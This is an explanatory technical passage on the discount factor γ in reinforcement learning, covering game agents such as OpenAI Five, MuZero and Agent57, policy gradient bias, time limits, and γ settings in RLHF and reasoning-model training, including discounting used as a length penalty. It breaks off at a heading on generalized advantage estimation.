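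Increasing the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds gave distant victories more weight relative to intermediate rewards. OpenAI Five received rewards for winning and for intermediate results such as collecting gold, killing opponents and destroying buildings. Ten minutes before the end of a game, victory has a weight of about 0.00005 with the 60-second horizon and 0.49 with the 840-second one, so an agent with the short horizon would give up almost no gold to improve its chance of winning. Even with the longer horizon, a victory 45 minutes away has a weight of about 0.04, so the intermediate rewards remained important early in the game. In an experiment on a simpler version with one player per side, OpenAI rewarded the agent only for winning or losing. The agent reached semi-professional level but learned about ten times more slowly.

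To test the effect of γ, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with several different horizons. Longer horizons led to higher win rates against the original agent, up to the longest they tried, which was between 6 and 12 minutes, though the gains became smaller. They used a trained agent because they expected long-term planning only in agents that were already highly skilled. This is also a reason to raise γ late in training rather than start high, because an agent that can't yet win a fight has little use for a strategy that takes ten minutes to work. Lower values also make early learning easier.

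The last increase, from 360 to 840 seconds, may have contributed little. Once the system's design was final, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch. They raised its horizon only from 180 to 360 seconds, and it won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. They conclude that the further increase to 840 seconds was not important. Rerun also differed from the original in other ways, mainly in never having to adapt to changes in the game and the network, so its success shows that 360 seconds was enough but not that it was better than 840.

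### Board games without discounting

The leading agents in chess, Go and shogi have used γ = 1. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, the predecessors of MuZero, received a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of the game, and no reward before that. Schrittwieser and colleagues kept this arrangement when they applied MuZero to board games, with 0 for a draw. They used discounting only for Atari, with γ = 0.997.

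Board games are short enough to make training without discounting (γ = 1) practical. Berner and colleagues put a typical chess game at 80 moves and a game of Go at 150, compared with 20,000 steps for Dota 2. With γ = 0.997, a result 150 moves away would still have a weight of 0.64, but discounting would change the objective. It would give a player a reason to hurry in a won position and to drag the game out in a lost one. At γ = 1 only the result matters, so a certain win in 100 moves is better than a 99% chance of winning in 10.

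Berner and colleagues also compare their system with AlphaStar, which reached professional level at the strategy game StarCraft II around the same time. Both systems learned from long games with hidden information and used similar training methods, but the comparison does not include AlphaStar's discount factor.

### Agents of 2026

Two papers from 2026 still use a discount factor of 0.99. One is *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, which trains agents on Atari-100K, a benchmark that limits experience to 100,000 steps, or less than two hours of play at four frames per action. A lower discount factor is reasonable here because Jiang and colleagues found that the best value for planning falls when data is scarce, but 0.99 is also the customary value.

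The other paper, *Physical Atari* (2026), presents a platform for reinforcement learning on real robots, which have to act in real time. It uses a discount factor of 0.99 per frame at 30 frames per second, which gives an effective horizon of 3.3 seconds, half that of the usual Atari setup with the same γ. Two papers can't establish what most current agents use, but they show that 0.99 is still in use despite the arguments for 0.997.

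### The settings compared

The clock times for Atari assume 15 decisions a second, except for the robot.

| System | γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Effective horizon (time) | Episode length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2013), Rainbow (2017) | 0.99 | 100 | 7 seconds | up to 30 minutes | *Rainbow* |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017), AlphaZero (2018), MuZero on board games (2019) | 1 | no limit | to the end of the game | one game | Schrittwieser and colleagues |
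| OpenAI Five (2018–2019) | 0.9978, rising to 0.99984 | 450, rising to 6,300 | 1 minute, rising to 14 | about 45 minutes | Berner and colleagues |
| R2D2 and MuZero on Atari (2019) | 0.997 | 333 | 22 seconds | up to 30 minutes | Schrittwieser and colleagues |
| Agent57 (2020) | 0.99 to 0.9999 | 100 to 10,000 | 7 seconds to 11 minutes | up to 30 minutes | Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues |
| MuJoCo tasks, usual setting (as of 2021) | 0.99 | 100 | depends on the task | 1,000 steps | Tang and colleagues |
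| Beyond The Rainbow (2024) | 0.997 | 333 | 22 seconds | one game | *Beyond The Rainbow* |
| Atari-100K agent (2026) | 0.99 | 100 | 7 seconds | one game | *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* |
| Robot (2026) | 0.99 | 100 | 3 seconds | one game, with a limit of 10 minutes without reward | *Physical Atari* |

Apart from the board-game agents, every system here has an effective horizon shorter than its longest episodes. The horizon is about 0.4% of the maximum episode length for Rainbow, 1.2% for MuZero on Atari and 10% for the MuJoCo tasks. OpenAI Five and Agent57, which have the highest settings, reach only about a third. Agents here train without discounting only when games are short and the result is the only reward.

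Strong agents with large amounts of training tended to use higher values of γ. OpenAI Five and Agent57 both started with shorter horizons and moved to longer ones, because OpenAI Five's engineers raised γ and Agent57's bandit often did the same. In both cases the aim was a better undiscounted result, either a win or a high score.

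## The discount factor as a training setting

Engineers usually train an agent on discounted returns and then judge it by its total undiscounted reward, as with the MuJoCo tasks. They choose γ as they choose a learning rate, by the scores it produces. It is therefore doubtful that the γ in a configuration file represents the agent's time preference, or how it trades early rewards against late ones.

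### The gap between objective and score

Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the learning metric, the discounted return that training maximizes, from the performance metric, the score researchers use to judge the result. The policy that maximizes the discounted return may not maximize the score. The metric gap is the difference between that policy's score and the highest achievable score, which even an agent that learns perfectly loses because of discounting.

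They computed this gap for small grid tasks in which an agent has 12 steps to collect good objects and avoid bad ones. In one task, the agent has to accept a small penalty to reach a large reward later, and a high γ gives the smaller gap. In another, a low γ is better because the agent picks up a small object on the way to a large, distant one, whereas with a high γ it goes for the large one first and runs out of time to reach the small one. In a third task, wind can blow the agent into a bad object, and an intermediate γ best balances that risk against a long detour. No γ closes the gap completely in this task, because the best action depends on how many steps remain and the discounted objective has no deadline.

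Raising γ towards 1 doesn't always bring the objective closer to the score. If the objective has no deadline, a high γ can make the agent work towards rewards that would arrive only after the episode ends.

### Why low discount factors often fail

A low γ can also make the optimal policy harder to find, even when it doesn't change which policy is optimal. Van Seijen and colleagues isolated this effect with a row of 50 states with a reward at each end. Always moving left is optimal for every γ, so the metric gap is zero. The learning algorithm worked for every γ when each state had its own table entry. When its value estimates shared parameters between neighbouring states, as a neural network's do, it failed below some threshold value of γ, and this threshold was higher when more states shared a parameter.

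Van Seijen and colleagues found evidence against a common explanation for poor performance at low γ, which is that the action gap becomes too small. The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. Performance hardly changed when they multiplied all rewards by 100, which makes the gaps 100 times larger, or when they added 100 to all action values, which makes the gaps much smaller relative to the values.

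They propose instead that the gaps become too uneven. In a row without randomness, the action gap is multiplied by γ with each step away from the reward. Over 40 steps, it shrinks by a third at γ = 0.99, but by a factor of about a trillion at γ = 0.5. An approximation with similar errors everywhere can be accurate enough to identify the best action near the reward but not far from it.

To test this, Van Seijen and colleagues built a version of DQN that learns the logarithm of the values, which evens out the gaps. On six Atari games they used for tuning, ordinary DQN did best with γ = 0.99 (an effective horizon of 100 steps) and the logarithmic version with γ = 0.96 (25 steps). The games and scoring were the same, so the difference in γ comes from the learning algorithm, not from valuing later points differently. They doubt that a smaller metric gap alone explains the good results at 0.96.

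### A lower γ as a penalty on large values

With little data, a low γ can help. Jiang and colleagues showed this for planning in a learned model, and Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found an exact reason for it in temporal-difference learning. This method estimates the value V(s) of a state by moving it towards r + γV(s′), where r is the reward and s′ the next state. With γ = 0.9 and learning rate α, the size of the update is

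α [r + 0.9 V(s′) − V(s)]

Taking out a factor of 1/1.1 gives the same quantity in another form:

(α/1.1) [1.1 r + 0.99 V(s′) − V(s) − 0.1 V(s)]

The second line is an update with γ = 0.99, rewards scaled up by 1.1, a slightly lower learning rate and one extra term, −0.1 V(s). A penalty of 0.05 V(s)² on the estimate would add that term. Such penalties are a form of regularization, which discourages extreme estimates so that a model doesn't fit the noise in its data. The two algorithms produce identical estimates after every update, so nobody could tell from the estimates whether an engineer had set γ to 0.9 or had kept it at 0.99 and added the penalty.

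Amit and colleagues also trained agents on MuJoCo tasks for at most 200,000 steps and scored them by undiscounted return. A γ of around 0.99 was best with 200,000 steps, and lower values generally did better with less data. For the four-legged Ant, the best γ with 100,000 steps was 0.8, an effective horizon of 5 steps. Keeping γ at 0.999 and penalizing the network's weights sometimes helped more than lowering γ and sometimes less. In small grid environments, lowering γ helped most when the data covered the states evenly and when the agent moved slowly between different parts of the environment.

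How far ahead an agent needs to plan also depends on what it can observe. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) generated 10,000 random environments with ten states and two actions, then made groups of states look identical to the agent. The Blackwell discount factor, above which the optimal policy no longer changes, tended to fall as more states looked alike. When all ten looked alike, γ = 0 gave the same optimal policy as higher values. An agent that can't tell states apart can't make use of having reached a better one, so it gains less from planning ahead.

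Lefebvre and Durand also used PPO to train agents to balance a pole on a cart. They compared five values of γ from 0 to 0.98, training ten agents for each combination of γ and sensor noise level. A γ of 0.98 worked best with exact sensors, but a lower γ could do better with moderate noise, and no γ worked with strong noise. The experiment covers only one simple task, so it is weak evidence for the general idea.

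### The missing factor γᵗ

PPO belongs to the policy gradient methods, which change the network's weights in the direction that should increase the expected return fastest. This direction is the gradient. For the discounted return from the start of an episode, it is

∇J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

Here E is the average over episodes, and Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected discounted return from step t onward after taking action aₜ in state sₜ. The last factor, ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ), is the change in the weights that makes this action more likely. A typical program works as follows:

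1. It runs the current policy and records the states, actions and rewards.
2. For each step t, it estimates the return rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, usually minus the average return expected from that state.
3. It multiplies this number by ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ).
4. It averages the results over all recorded steps, with equal weight, and changes the network's weights in that direction.

The program applies discounting only in the second operation and omits the γᵗ in the formula, as do the MuJoCo agents described earlier. The undiscounted gradient also has no γᵗ, but it uses undiscounted returns. The program therefore combines the step weights of the undiscounted objective with the returns of the discounted one.

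Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, show the consequence with an episode of at most two choices. At the first, the agent continues with probability p or stops. If it continues, it earns 1 point with probability q at the second choice. The expected return is pq without discounting and γpq with it. One parameter controls p and another controls q. Writing p′ and q′ for the rates at which the probabilities change with their parameters, the directions are:

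| Direction | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted gradient | γp′q | γpq′ |
| Undiscounted gradient | p′q | pq′ |
| Usual program | γp′q | pq′ |

The usual program takes one entry from each gradient, and the resulting direction isn't the gradient of any other objective either. For any smooth function, differentiating the first entry of its gradient by the second parameter gives the same result as differentiating the second entry by the first parameter. Here the results are γp′q′ and p′q′, which are equal only if γ = 1. In a single-step episode, the factor the program leaves out is γ⁰ = 1, so omitting it changes nothing.

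The program's direction still raises both returns in this example, but Nota and Thomas also constructed a case in which it leads to the worst possible policy. An agent makes two choices that matter, and one parameter sets the probability of action A for both. Always choosing A brings rewards of +1, −2 and +100, and always choosing B brings −1, +2 and −100. If γ is 0, each action gets credit only for its immediate reward, so the first choice favours A by 2 points and the second favours B by 4. Without the factor γᵗ, both choices have equal weight, so training moves towards always choosing B. The total is then −99 instead of 99, and even the first reward, the only one included in the discounted objective, is −1 instead of +1. With the factor, the second choice would have weight 0 and training would move towards A. Nota and Thomas say that similar cases exist for γ = 0.99 and above in longer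 tasks. The shared parameter is realistic, because networks also share parameters between states.

They found that all eight policy gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular library, leave out γᵗ. Only one of the eight original papers mentions the omission. Their proof covers the plain update described here and doesn't carry over directly to complete algorithms such as PPO, which modify that update further.

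### Why the usual update works anyway

Tang and colleagues explain why the update is often useful. The expected undiscounted total of an episode equals an average of discounted values:

total = E[ V(s₀) + (1 − γ)(V(s₁) + V(s₂) + …) ]

Changing the policy affects this total by changing both the values of the states and which states the agent visits. The usual update includes all of the first effect but omits the second. In the example with actions A and B, it leaves out the second action's effect on whether the agent ends up at +100 or −100.

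Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, proves that the missing part is at most a constant times 1 − γ. In the table above, the first entry is only 1% too small at γ = 0.99. But the constant can be very large in long episodes with many states, so γ = 0.99 doesn't guarantee a small error there.

Nota also proves that, despite this error, the policy approaches a point where the gradient of the undiscounted total reward is zero if γ rises towards 1 quickly enough while the learning rate falls. This point may not be the best policy. If the learning rate after i updates is proportional to 1/i, then 1 − γ has to shrink at least that fast, so the effective horizon has to grow at least in proportion to the number of updates. The proof assumes exact gradients and a smoothness condition that standard networks rarely meet.

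Engineers were already raising γ during training before this proof, as OpenAI did for its Dota 2 agent. François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst tried it in deep reinforcement learning in 2015, and Lefebvre and Durand cite their work as a sign that even a naive rule for choosing γ can have a large effect. When an agent is trained this way, a single published value of γ describes only part of its training.

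In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) tested both parts of the usual practice on MuJoCo tasks. They used a simplified PPO with two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates values. They first set undiscounted total reward as the goal and varied only the critic's γ, from 0.95 to 1. The best γ was always below 1, and γ = 1 usually lowered the score.

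Less noise in the returns explains part of this but probably not all. Zhang and colleagues gave the critic extra samples of what could happen next in each state, which should reduce noise. This generally did no harm at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 1 it clearly lowered the score in four of six tasks, apparently because the critic's estimates were poor for states it hadn't trained on.

They then took the discounted return as the goal and restored the missing γᵗ to the update. The usual version without γᵗ still did better in 8 of 12 combinations of task and γ, even though including γᵗ made the update follow the correct gradient. The late steps that γᵗ nearly removes are useful training data, since running well at step 800 takes much the same skill as at step 8.

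To check this explanation, Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign of all rewards after the point where γᵗ falls below 0.05, which is step 299 for γ = 0.99. This barely changes the discounted return from the start, but behavior that earns reward early in an episode is now penalized later. The version with γᵗ then outperformed the usual update by a wide margin in 10 of 12 cases. The usual update therefore does train the agent to pursue late rewards once it is near them.

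### What happens at the time limit

Training programs often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, even if the task could go on. The value assigned to the last state then affects the horizon that the agent learns. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, compare three ways of handling this cutoff.

When an episode reaches its time limit, the program can treat the limit as a true ending, so the value of the last step is its reward r. This is the right choice if only rewards before the limit matter, but the agent then needs to know how much time is left. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a state occurs just before the end or long before it, and it learns an average of the two values. Pardo and colleagues therefore also tested agents that receive the remaining time as an input. Alternatively, the program can use r + γV(s′) at the limit, as at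 any other step. This is called bootstrapping, because the value estimate V(s′) replaces rewards that the agent never observed.

A small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20 illustrates the difference. An agent loses 1 point per move, and each episode lasts at most 3 steps. All three agents used γ = 0.99. The agent without a clock always headed for the nearest goal, even if it couldn't get there in time. The agent with a clock went to the nearest goal if there was time and otherwise stayed where it was. The bootstrapping agent headed for the 50-point goal, even from squares too far away to reach it in one episode.

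The same choice affects whether a simulated robot stays upright. Hopper is a one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward, and its episode ends if it falls. An agent informed of its 300-step limit learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, which gained distance but would have led to a fall had the simulation continued. Another agent, trained on episodes of only 200 steps but with bootstrapping at the limit, learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

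A time limit on episodes doesn't always cap the horizon. If the program bootstraps at the limit, the return includes estimated rewards from after it, as if the episode had continued. The return still excludes the next episode, because the program estimates the value of the last state before the reset, not the first state after it. If the program treats the limit as a true ending, the horizon shrinks as the limit approaches.

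Mistakes at the time limit matter more when γ is high. Pardo and colleagues found that PPO often became unstable at γ = 1 when the agent's input didn't include the remaining time. On Hopper, the agent sometimes learned to stand still and collect the small reward for not falling.

### What a published γ reveals

A published γ gives the weight of a delayed reward in the training signal for a single action. Training gives the agent almost no direct incentive to give up a point of immediate reward for a modest reward far beyond the effective horizon. The agent can still learn behaviour that leads to such a late reward if the same behaviour also leads to reward soon.

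The discount factor γ alone doesn't show how an agent will behave near the end of an episode. Two Hopper agents trained with γ = 0.99 can behave differently because of one line of code, with one diving at the time limit and the other continuing to hop. Late rewards can also influence which agent engineers keep, even if every candidate trained with a low γ and therefore a short horizon. Amit and colleagues recommend trying several values of γ for each task and amount of data. If engineers do this and keep the agent with the highest undiscounted total reward, they are selecting for late rewards too.

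A γ close to 1 is also weak evidence of farsighted behaviour. It means that late rewards counted in the returns, but in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, Zhang and colleagues' agents usually scored lower at γ = 1 than at lower values. Researchers have to test whether an agent has learned to give up early rewards for later ones by offering it that choice and observing what it does.

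## Language models trained on single responses

Language models first learn to predict text, then go through reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, the model writes one response to a prompt from a dataset, the training program scores it, and the episode ends. Engineers nearly always set γ to 1 in this kind of training. This would give an Atari agent an extremely long horizon, but here the return covers only the tokens of a single response.

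### Where the score comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the score comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts human judgements. People compare several responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes this process for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. About 40 contractors supplied the human data, ranking four to nine responses to each prompt.

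In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the response instead. For example, it may compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run tests on code. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. As in RLHF, each episode consists of a prompt, a response and one reward at the end.

### Tokens or whole responses as actions

There are two ways to describe such an episode. In the token-level version, each token is an action, and every reward is 0 until the model ends its response. In the response-level version, the whole response is a single action. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, in which the model is given a context (the prompt), acts once and receives a reward.

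The bandit and token-level versions have the same objective if γ = 1 and the only reward comes at the end of the response. Training in the bandit version maximizes the expected score r of a response. In the token-level version, the return from the first token is 0 + 0 + … + r = r, so training maximizes the same expected score.

They also lead to the same basic policy gradient update. The bandit update multiplies the score by ∇log π(y|x), where x is the prompt and y the response. A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, so the logarithm is a sum:

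log π(y|x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

In the token-level version, the return from every token onward is r, so the program multiplies each term's gradient by r, and the sum equals the bandit update. Most programs leave out the factor γᵗ, but this makes no difference here because γᵗ equals 1.

With γ below 1, the token-level and bandit versions give different returns. If a three-token response earns a score of 1 and γ is 0.9, the returns from its three tokens are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The bandit has only one step, so its return is 1 whatever the value of γ. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that RLHF uses γ = 1 because it optimizes the complete response, not individual tokens.

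PPO trains a value network that predicts the return from each token. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common choice for reasoning tasks, doesn't use one. Instead, it samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. It assigns the result, called the advantage, to every token in the response, so its standard formula contains no discount factor γ.

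One common practice breaks the equivalence even without discounting (γ = 1). Many programs divide each response's contribution to the update by its number of tokens, which Lambert notes isn't part of the formal derivation. Each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer is then penalized half as much as each token in a 500-token one, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones.

### The penalty for leaving the original model

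RLHF usually penalizes the model for moving away from where it was before reinforcement learning. Without this penalty, the model can learn to write responses that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) tested a range of penalty strengths. Summaries improved under light optimization but got worse as the model moved further from its starting point, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

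Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtract the penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here ρ is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the model's responses, is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, so the penalty is called a KL penalty.

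The logarithm again splits into a sum over tokens, so a program can apply the penalty token by token. InstructGPT's training did this with β = 0.02. At that setting, a token that is twice as likely under the trained model as under the original model lowers the reward by about 0.014 points.

With a per-token penalty, the final score is no longer the only reward. At γ = 1 the objective is still the same as the bandit's, because the token penalties add up to the penalty for the whole response. In PPO, a token's return includes only the penalties from that token onward. RLOO, a simpler algorithm that Lambert describes, adds up all the penalties and gives every token the total. An earlier penalty doesn't depend on a later token, so the two methods' updates are the same on average and differ only in noise.

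GRPO usually puts the penalty directly into the loss function instead of the reward. The gradient of this term treats the preceding text as fixed, so it discourages each token from departing from the original model but doesn't discourage an early token that makes later departures more likely. The penalty then works as if γ were 0, while the final score still counts in full for every token.

A discount factor below 1 would also change the balance between score and penalty. At γ = 0.99, the return from the first token of a 1,000-token response would include that token's full penalty but only 0.004% of the final score. Training would leave the opening of the response mostly unchanged and improve only the last few hundred tokens.

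### Settings from 2019 to 2022

Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 for 2 million episodes, each a single prompt and response, with γ = 1. In some of their tasks, the model continued a book excerpt in a given style, such as a more positive one, and wrote only 24 tokens. A γ of 0.99, the usual setting for games, would still have left the first token with about 79% of the reward.

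*Learning to summarize from human feedback* applies the method to summaries of Reddit posts, with a target length below 48 tokens. It explicitly uses the token-level version, in which each token is a step and γ is 1. The reward model scores only the complete summary, and the episode ends when the model ends its text.

InstructGPT's responses could be much longer, up to about 1,000 tokens. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the environment as a bandit that presents a random customer prompt, receives a response, returns a reward and ends the episode. The γ in the paper's training objective is the weight of an extra term that preserves the model's ability to predict ordinary text, not a discount factor. Some of the models use γ = 0, which could be misread to mean that they were trained to maximize only the immediate reward.

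### Training since 2025

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before giving a final answer. Even so, Yang and colleagues found in June 2026 that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ to 1, and that researchers rarely try other values.

*Algorithm Design*, the documentation for the training program AsyncWebRL, shows this setting in code. The program sets every token's reward to zero, except that the last token before the end marker receives the score. It then works backwards with γ = 1 and GAE λ = 1, so it carries the full score to every earlier token without replacing any of it with a value estimate.

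The main changes since InstructGPT concern other settings. According to Lambert, many programs for reasoning tasks drop the KL penalty, which again leaves the final score as the only reward. PPO and GRPO limit how far an update can push the probability of each token. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a 2025 variant of GRPO, is closer to the response-level view because it applies that limit to the whole response. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives a GSPO configuration with the KL penalty set to zero.

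### Where the horizon ends

The horizon in this kind of training is the end of the response, because the return excludes later episodes even at γ = 1. Training therefore doesn't reward or penalize a response for its effect on later conversations. The same applies within a conversation if each reply is its own episode. Earlier messages are part of the prompt, but later ones don't count towards the return.

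The score can still reflect later consequences if the people judging the responses consider them. Under the labeling instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations, asking for clarification counts as helpful when an instruction is too confusing. A clarifying question helps the user only after they answer it, but if the labelers who supply training data apply the same standard, the question earns a high score immediately. The model is then rewarded for what labelers expect to happen next rather than for what actually happens.

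Responses can also affect later episodes through training. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting human judgements of new responses during training and retrained the reward model 19 times on the growing set, so a response in one episode could change the scores in later ones. But the return for the earlier episode didn't include those later scores, so the update gave the model no credit for influencing them.

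### Why a discount per token must be very small

Token-level training is very sensitive to γ when responses are long. The table shows the fraction of the final reward that remains after discounting at tokens 48, 1,000 and 10,000 steps before the reward.

| γ per token | 48 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 62% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 37% | 0.005% |
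| 0.9999 | 99.5% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.99999 | 99.95% | 99% | 90% |

At γ = 0.99, only about 10⁻⁴⁴ of the reward remains over 10,000 tokens. Even 0.9999, the highest value in Agent57, leaves just 37%.

Discounting also changes which responses are best. Suppose a model can answer correctly 80% of the time by writing 2,000 tokens, or 78% of the time by writing 1,000. The longer answer is better only if

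0.80 × γ²⁰⁰⁰ > 0.78 × γ¹⁰⁰⁰

which means that γ¹⁰⁰⁰ must exceed 0.975, so γ must be above about 0.999975. This corresponds to an effective horizon of about 39,500 tokens, almost 20 times the length of the longer answer. An effective horizon of 2,000 tokens (γ = 0.9995) would cover the whole answer in a loose sense, but the discounted values would be 0.29 for the longer answer and 0.47 for the shorter one.

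In this setting, γ determines how much accuracy must improve to justify a longer response. At γ = 0.999975, another 1,000 tokens are worthwhile if they raise the chance of success by more than about 2.5% relative to its current value. At R2D2's value of 0.997, they would have to make success 20 times as likely.

Discounting favours short responses only when the reward is positive. Reward models often have an average score near zero, so many responses get negative scores. With discounting, one of these responses would get a better return by being longer, as slower runs do in the Atari game Skiing. This problem doesn't arise with rewards of 0 and 1.

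### Discounting as a length penalty

The model's output determines when a response ends, so a training method can change episode length by changing the training objective. A survey by Yang and colleagues describes several methods that limit length by changing the reward while keeping γ at 1. ThinkPrune gives no reward to responses above a token limit and tightens the limit over several rounds of training. DAPO subtracts a penalty that grows as a response runs further past a threshold. Discounting could also limit length, but the survey calls this option largely unexplored.

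Ayoub and colleagues explored discounting by multiplying the reward for a correct answer by γᴷ, where K is the number of reasoning tokens in the response. This reduces the score of the whole response, whereas ordinary discounting would give early tokens less credit than late ones. The problem is still, in effect, a contextual bandit with a reward that depends on length.

Discounting does not apply to the tokens of the final answer or to a separate reward for correct formatting. When the researchers discounted every token, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell by about 0.5% to 1%. The model sometimes left out formatting tags that the checker needed, or shortened the answer by dropping zeros from large numbers.

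#### Accuracy first, then length

Their theoretical argument starts from an approximation. Let p be the probability that a model answers correctly and L the average length of its correct responses. If γ is close to 1, the expected discounted reward is approximately

p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

The error is at most ½(H − 1)(H − 2)(1 − γ)², where H is the maximum length. For H = 2,048 and γ = 0.9999995, this bound is about 0.0000005. For H = 10,000 and γ = 0.9999, it is about 0.5, which is too large for the approximation to be useful.

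As γ approaches 1, the length term shrinks towards zero, so a policy with higher accuracy p has the higher discounted reward once γ is close enough to 1, however long its responses are. If two policies are equally accurate, the one with the shorter correct responses has the higher reward. Ayoub and colleagues conclude that a policy that stays optimal for all γ sufficiently close to 1 has the highest possible accuracy and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct responses. For a finite set of policies, this holds for every γ between the Blackwell discount factor and 1.

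A language model that samples its tokens has infinitely many possible policies. The researchers therefore apply the result to models that always choose the most likely token, which have only finitely many possible policies when response length is limited. They also tested their models this way. The theorem shows only that a small enough discount need not reduce the best achievable accuracy. It doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy or predict how much shorter the responses will become.

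The length L includes only correct responses, because a wrong answer receives a reward of 0 regardless of its length. A fixed penalty per token, which the researchers treat as equivalent to discounting, would also give long wrong answers a lower reward than short ones. Discounting alone doesn't reward a model for stopping early on a problem it can't solve.

#### The values of γ and how they work

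Ayoub and colleagues chose γ by trial and error, looking for the lowest value that kept accuracy on the training problems at least as high as it was without discounting. Engineers often choose γ for games and control in the same way.

A separate test on GSM8K with the small model Qwen3 1.7B used values of γ from 0.9999995 to 1. Lower values reliably shortened the responses but could also reduce accuracy. Even the lowest value corresponds to an effective horizon of 2 million tokens and reduces the reward for a correct 600-token response by only 0.03%.

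GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably explains why such a small discount has any effect. Suppose the program samples two correct answers, one with 200 reasoning tokens and one with 400. At γ = 0.9999995, their rewards are 0.9999 and 0.9998. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for one right and one wrong answer. Programs usually add a small constant to the standard deviation, which weakens but doesn't remove this effect. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, correctness determines nearly all of the difference in advantage. The discount therefore favors shorter answers mainly on problems that the model already solves reliably.

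So γ is also a poor guide to how strongly training favours short answers. By the exchange rate above, 1,000 tokens are worth only 0.05% of the success rate when γ is 0.9999995, but GRPO can turn a much smaller difference into a full-sized update.

When strongly pushed towards brevity, the model could also change too quickly, learning to stop early and losing its ability to reason. To counter this, training included a KL penalty relative to a recent copy of the model, and that copy was replaced at regular intervals. The penalty limits how fast the model can change, but not how far it eventually moves from the original.

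#### Results

Ayoub and colleagues trained two smaller models on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder problems. They trained two larger models on part of another maths dataset, DeepScaleR, and tested them on four other benchmarks. Discounted training produces shorter responses and therefore less data per problem. Where this mattered, they adjusted the number of responses to make the total amounts of data comparable. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of problems the model solved with its first answer, and length is the average number of tokens per response.

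| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Length, γ = 1 | Length, γ < 1 | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06 | 91.07 | 218 | 170 | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87 | 81.07 | 125 | 109 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80 | 64.55 | 491 | 385 | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.48 | 24.75 | 328 | 258 | 22% |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.00 | 61.00 | 1,134 | 716 | 37% |
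| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.00 | 19.33 | 1,264 | 800 | 37% |
| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 28.46 | 29.85 | 554 | 318 | 43% |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.91 | 35.67 | 1,060 | 708 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.00 | 59.50 | 737 | 582 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.00 | 10.67 | 891 | 700 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MINERVA | 27.21 | 27.43 | 522 | 437 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.13 | 34.76 | 798 | 684 | 14% |

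Responses became 13% to 43% shorter in all twelve comparisons. The evidence that accuracy stays the same is strongest for GSM8K and MATH, where average accuracy over three training runs, with ten evaluations each, differed by less than 0.3 percentage points.

The large gains on AMC 2023 and AIME 2025 are weaker evidence that shorter reasoning is more accurate. AIME has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's gain of 5.33 points is fewer than two problems. The training data also included AMC problems from earlier years. On OLYMPIAD, the two models scored 1.24 and 0.37 points lower with discounting.

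## How far back credit for a reward reaches

The credit-assignment horizon is the number of steps back that a reward directly changes the training signal. In PPO it depends on λ as well as γ, and it is often far shorter than the episode. With γ = 1, for example, a reward at the end of a 10,000-token response counts in full in the objective, but training may still fail to pass any credit for it back to the first few thousand tokens.

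### Generalized advantage estimation

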